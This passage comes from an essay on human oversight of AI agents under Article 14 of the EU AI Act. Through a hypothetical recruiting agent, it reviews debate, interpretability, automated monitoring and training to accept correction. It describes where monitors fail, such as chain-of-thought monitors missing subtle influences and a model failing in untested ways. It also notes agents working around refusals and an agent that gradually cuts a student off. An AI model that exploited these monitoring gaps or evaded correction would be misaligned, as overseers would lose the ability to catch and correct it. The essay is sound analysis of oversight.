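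Carro and colleagues found two ways to get more accurate verdicts from the same judges. When they combined several judges' votes and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy reached 65.3 per cent. Individual answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of answers were that confident. A company could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, but the expert would then have to review most of the answers.

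Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models produced mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. A company therefore can't assume that a method that helps human judges will still work when AI replaces them.

The comparison with a single adviser matters because most people use AI that way. The recruiter gets one ranking and no counterargument from a second system. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and the accuracy of those with mainstream beliefs fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent when a single AI adviser contradicted them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

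Debate may also work less well as systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, in a comparison of four oversight games, success rates fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger. The method is so far confined to research. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

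### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers that a model computes while it handles a request. They work out what patterns in those numbers stand for and how they affect the result. In a system that ranks job applicants, a specialist might find a pattern that responds to career gaps and lowers an applicant's score. Researchers can also use such patterns to change a model. Carro and colleagues used them to push small open models towards true or false beliefs about a subject.

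The main weakness is that an accurate account may not help the person who has to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that explanations and transparency do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention. They cite, among other studies, a 2024 experiment on personnel selection in which explanations did not reduce the damage from wrong AI advice. The manager needs someone to translate the specialist's finding into terms she can use, such as "applicants who took parental leave lose about forty places".

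### Watching actions and stated reasoning

An automated monitor processes a record of what a system did and often its stated reasoning, the text many models write while working towards an answer. It produces alarms or scores, and a company can connect it to a switch that pauses the system. Its main weakness is that nobody sees the problems it misses.

OpenAI has published figures on a monitor for its own coding agents. The monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alarms, which OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed. Many of these alarms came from staff testing the monitor. No real conversation triggered the highest-severity alarm. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported independently.

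A monitor can save people a lot of reading. At one minute per run, a person would need about 190 years of full-time work to read 20 million runs. Reviewing 1,000 alarms at ten minutes each would take 167 hours.

They show much less about how many incidents the monitor missed. Employees mostly report what they happen to notice, so catching everything they report is a low standard. OpenAI could have people read a random sample of runs that triggered no alarm, but rare failures are hard to find this way. If people read 3,000 such runs and found nothing wrong, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 20,000 missed cases among 20 million runs.

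A monitor that reads a model's stated reasoning has further limits. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the reasoning has to be present and legible, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that even faithful reasoning is useful only if the monitor can detect dangerous behaviour from it. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), a monitor built on GPT-5 could miss a subtle influence on a model's decision even when it was told exactly which influence to look for. OpenAI expects stated reasoning to become less useful for monitoring if training puts enough pressure on it.

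Judging single actions isn't enough for agents that work for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed during internal use in ways earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and now also asks "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" This is the right question for the recruiting agent that reads salary data and then posts documents in a shared folder. But people decided to pause the model before the new monitoring was added, and no monitor could have given them the authority to do that.

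### Training a system to accept correction

Developers can also train a system to stop when someone tells it to, to ask when it is unsure, and not to work around a refusal. Training uses a set of situations, with scores for the system's behaviour in each, to change the system. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models the choice of when to ask mathematically. An agent and a person share a reward that is reduced by safety violations and by involving the person. The paper proves that, under these assumptions, there is a safe way for the two to behave that needs the least oversight, and that neither can gain by switching alone to another safe way of behaving.

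The proof depends on a reward that correctly counts safety violations. In the recruiting case, somebody would have to assign a number to the harm of writing to an applicant's current boss, and the agent would give no weight to a harm that nobody listed. This reliance on foresight is also the method's main weakness in practice, because training covers the situations developers thought of. With its long-running model, OpenAI had to build new tests from failures it hadn't foreseen.

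*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. Users approve nearly everything, so this could happen if a developer treated every approval as a sign that the agent had behaved well.

### What each method leaves undone

Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to understand a system, interpret its output, detect problems and stop it. Each technical oversight method helps most with one of these tasks.

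| Method | Duty it can help meet | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Interpreting: a person can better judge an answer outside her expertise | Freedom from steering: a persuasive system can also win her over to a false answer |
| Interpretability | Understanding: specialists can find out what a system responds to | Contestation: the applicant gains no right to see or dispute their findings |
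| Automated monitoring | Detecting: a person can concentrate on a few suspicious cases | Accountability: an alarm doesn't oblige anyone to act or to answer for the result |
| Training to accept correction | Stopping: the system is less likely to work around a halt | Legitimacy: someone still has to decide whose corrections the system should accept |

The last column gives only the most obvious gap for each method. None of the four addresses whether the company should use an agent to reject people at all. The gaps also remain if a company buys all four. It would then have a well-behaved agent, good alarms and a clear account of how the agent works, but the applicant might still have nobody to call.

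### Whether an AI monitor counts as human oversight

Suppose the recruiting agent takes 3,600 actions an hour and a second AI system checks every one. The manager gets about five alarms a day and can stop the agent at any time. Article 14 requires that "natural persons" can oversee a high-risk system, so the monitor can't be the overseer. But the article doesn't forbid the manager from using software, and it mentions tools for interpreting a system's output. The dispute is over whether she is overseeing the agent or only responding to the monitor's alarms.

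*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as a standard of capability, under which a person must be able to override the system and not merely be present. The manager could meet that standard without reading every action. But Baum and Laux expect an overseer to be able to "consciously monitor operations", and five alarms a day might not be enough for that.

People who accept the arrangement argue that nobody can read 3,600 actions an hour, so without the monitor the manager would see only a tiny sample of what the agent does. The longest Claude Code runs had nearly doubled in length in three months, and Anthropic concluded that effective oversight of agents will need new forms of monitoring after release. Human overseers of fast agents therefore need automated help, but it doesn't follow that a person who has such help is overseeing the agent.

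Bodkin and colleagues explain how a human overseer could become a figurehead. They focus on AI companies' own research, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of new code. They think the volume of output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does, and they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer review comments per line. Comments per line is a crude measure, since automated checks may have removed the errors that people used to comment on, but their conclusion that approval without comprehension is meaningless doesn't depend on it.

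The manager's case has the same problem. If the agent and the monitor both treat a career gap as a sign of weakness, the monitor raises no alarm, and she assumes the agent is working properly. When the pattern comes out, she is the person formally responsible for oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a legal analysis that calls such a person a "liability sponge", much like Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

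Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits as a remedy. Independent auditors pick a piece of work, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without AI help, much as a student defends a thesis. If they can't, development of that work stops until they can. The standard is demanding, but a team may share the knowledge, and nobody has to explain a model's inner workings better than the industry can. An auditor could ask our manager what the monitor looks for and which errors it would probably miss. The audits are only a proposal, so it is unclear whether they would improve understanding or just teach people to prepare for the audit.

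A manager shouldn't have to understand every action an AI agent takes, just as a head of personnel is in charge of her staff without reading every letter they send. This comparison only partly holds, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Employees pick up an organisation's values through training and daily contact, and their manager can ask whether they see why something matters. She can't rely on either with an AI agent, so she has to state beforehand what she would expect a good employee to know.

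They therefore want people to do most of their overseeing before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, the responsible person sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions under which it must hand over to her. For the recruiting agent, she could write:

- Fill the post with a qualified person.
- Never contact an applicant's current employer.
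- Don't count parental leave against anyone.
- Stop and call me if you are about to reject more than half the applicants with a career gap.

Afterwards, the overseer reads the records for patterns and revises the rules. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles a professor's correspondence. It declines one low-priority meeting after another, each for a good reason, and over time cuts a student off from supervision. The professor had no written rule that students come first because she had never needed one.

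An escalation doesn't have to stop all the work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that software trace which planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval and continue with the others. For example, the agent can keep booking interview rooms while the manager decides whether it may write to a referee.

Baum and colleagues argue that this arrangement is compatible with Article 14, but that a company should not yet deploy a high-risk agent if the person in charge can't express her rules properly, read the records and change the rules in time. In their view, whether deploying it anyway would also break the law depends on the case. Baum and Laux worked on both this account and the taxonomy that describes oversight as corrective, so neither independently supports the other. The account is philosophical, and no experiment has compared its results with those of ordinary monitoring.

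Written rules and inspection schedules can become a formality. A company can check whether this has happened by planting errors and testing the human overseer as well as the software. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, the time and mental effort they take, and how well people recover from a failure. The planted errors should include some that the software monitor is known to miss, because otherwise the test mostly measures the monitor.

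The middle position seems the most defensible reading of Article 14, provided that the manager, besides answering alarms, decides what triggers them, regularly reads some of what the monitor lets through, and can stop the agent. If the supplier chose the triggers and she only answers the five alarms, the supplier is doing more of the overseeing than she is.

This arrangement also makes it clearer who owes an explanation. Baum and colleagues hold that the person who sets the rules must answer for harm that falls within her role, even if she did nothing wrong. She isn't necessarily to blame, because she may be able to show that her rules were reasonable. If the agent ignored the rules, its provider must answer too.

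An applicant can use readable records only if someone recognises her right to ask and she has the means to pursue it. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the records provide neither. If the agent and the monitor both misjudge her, her case will not be among the manager's five alarms, so she needs a way to reach a person without relying on either system.
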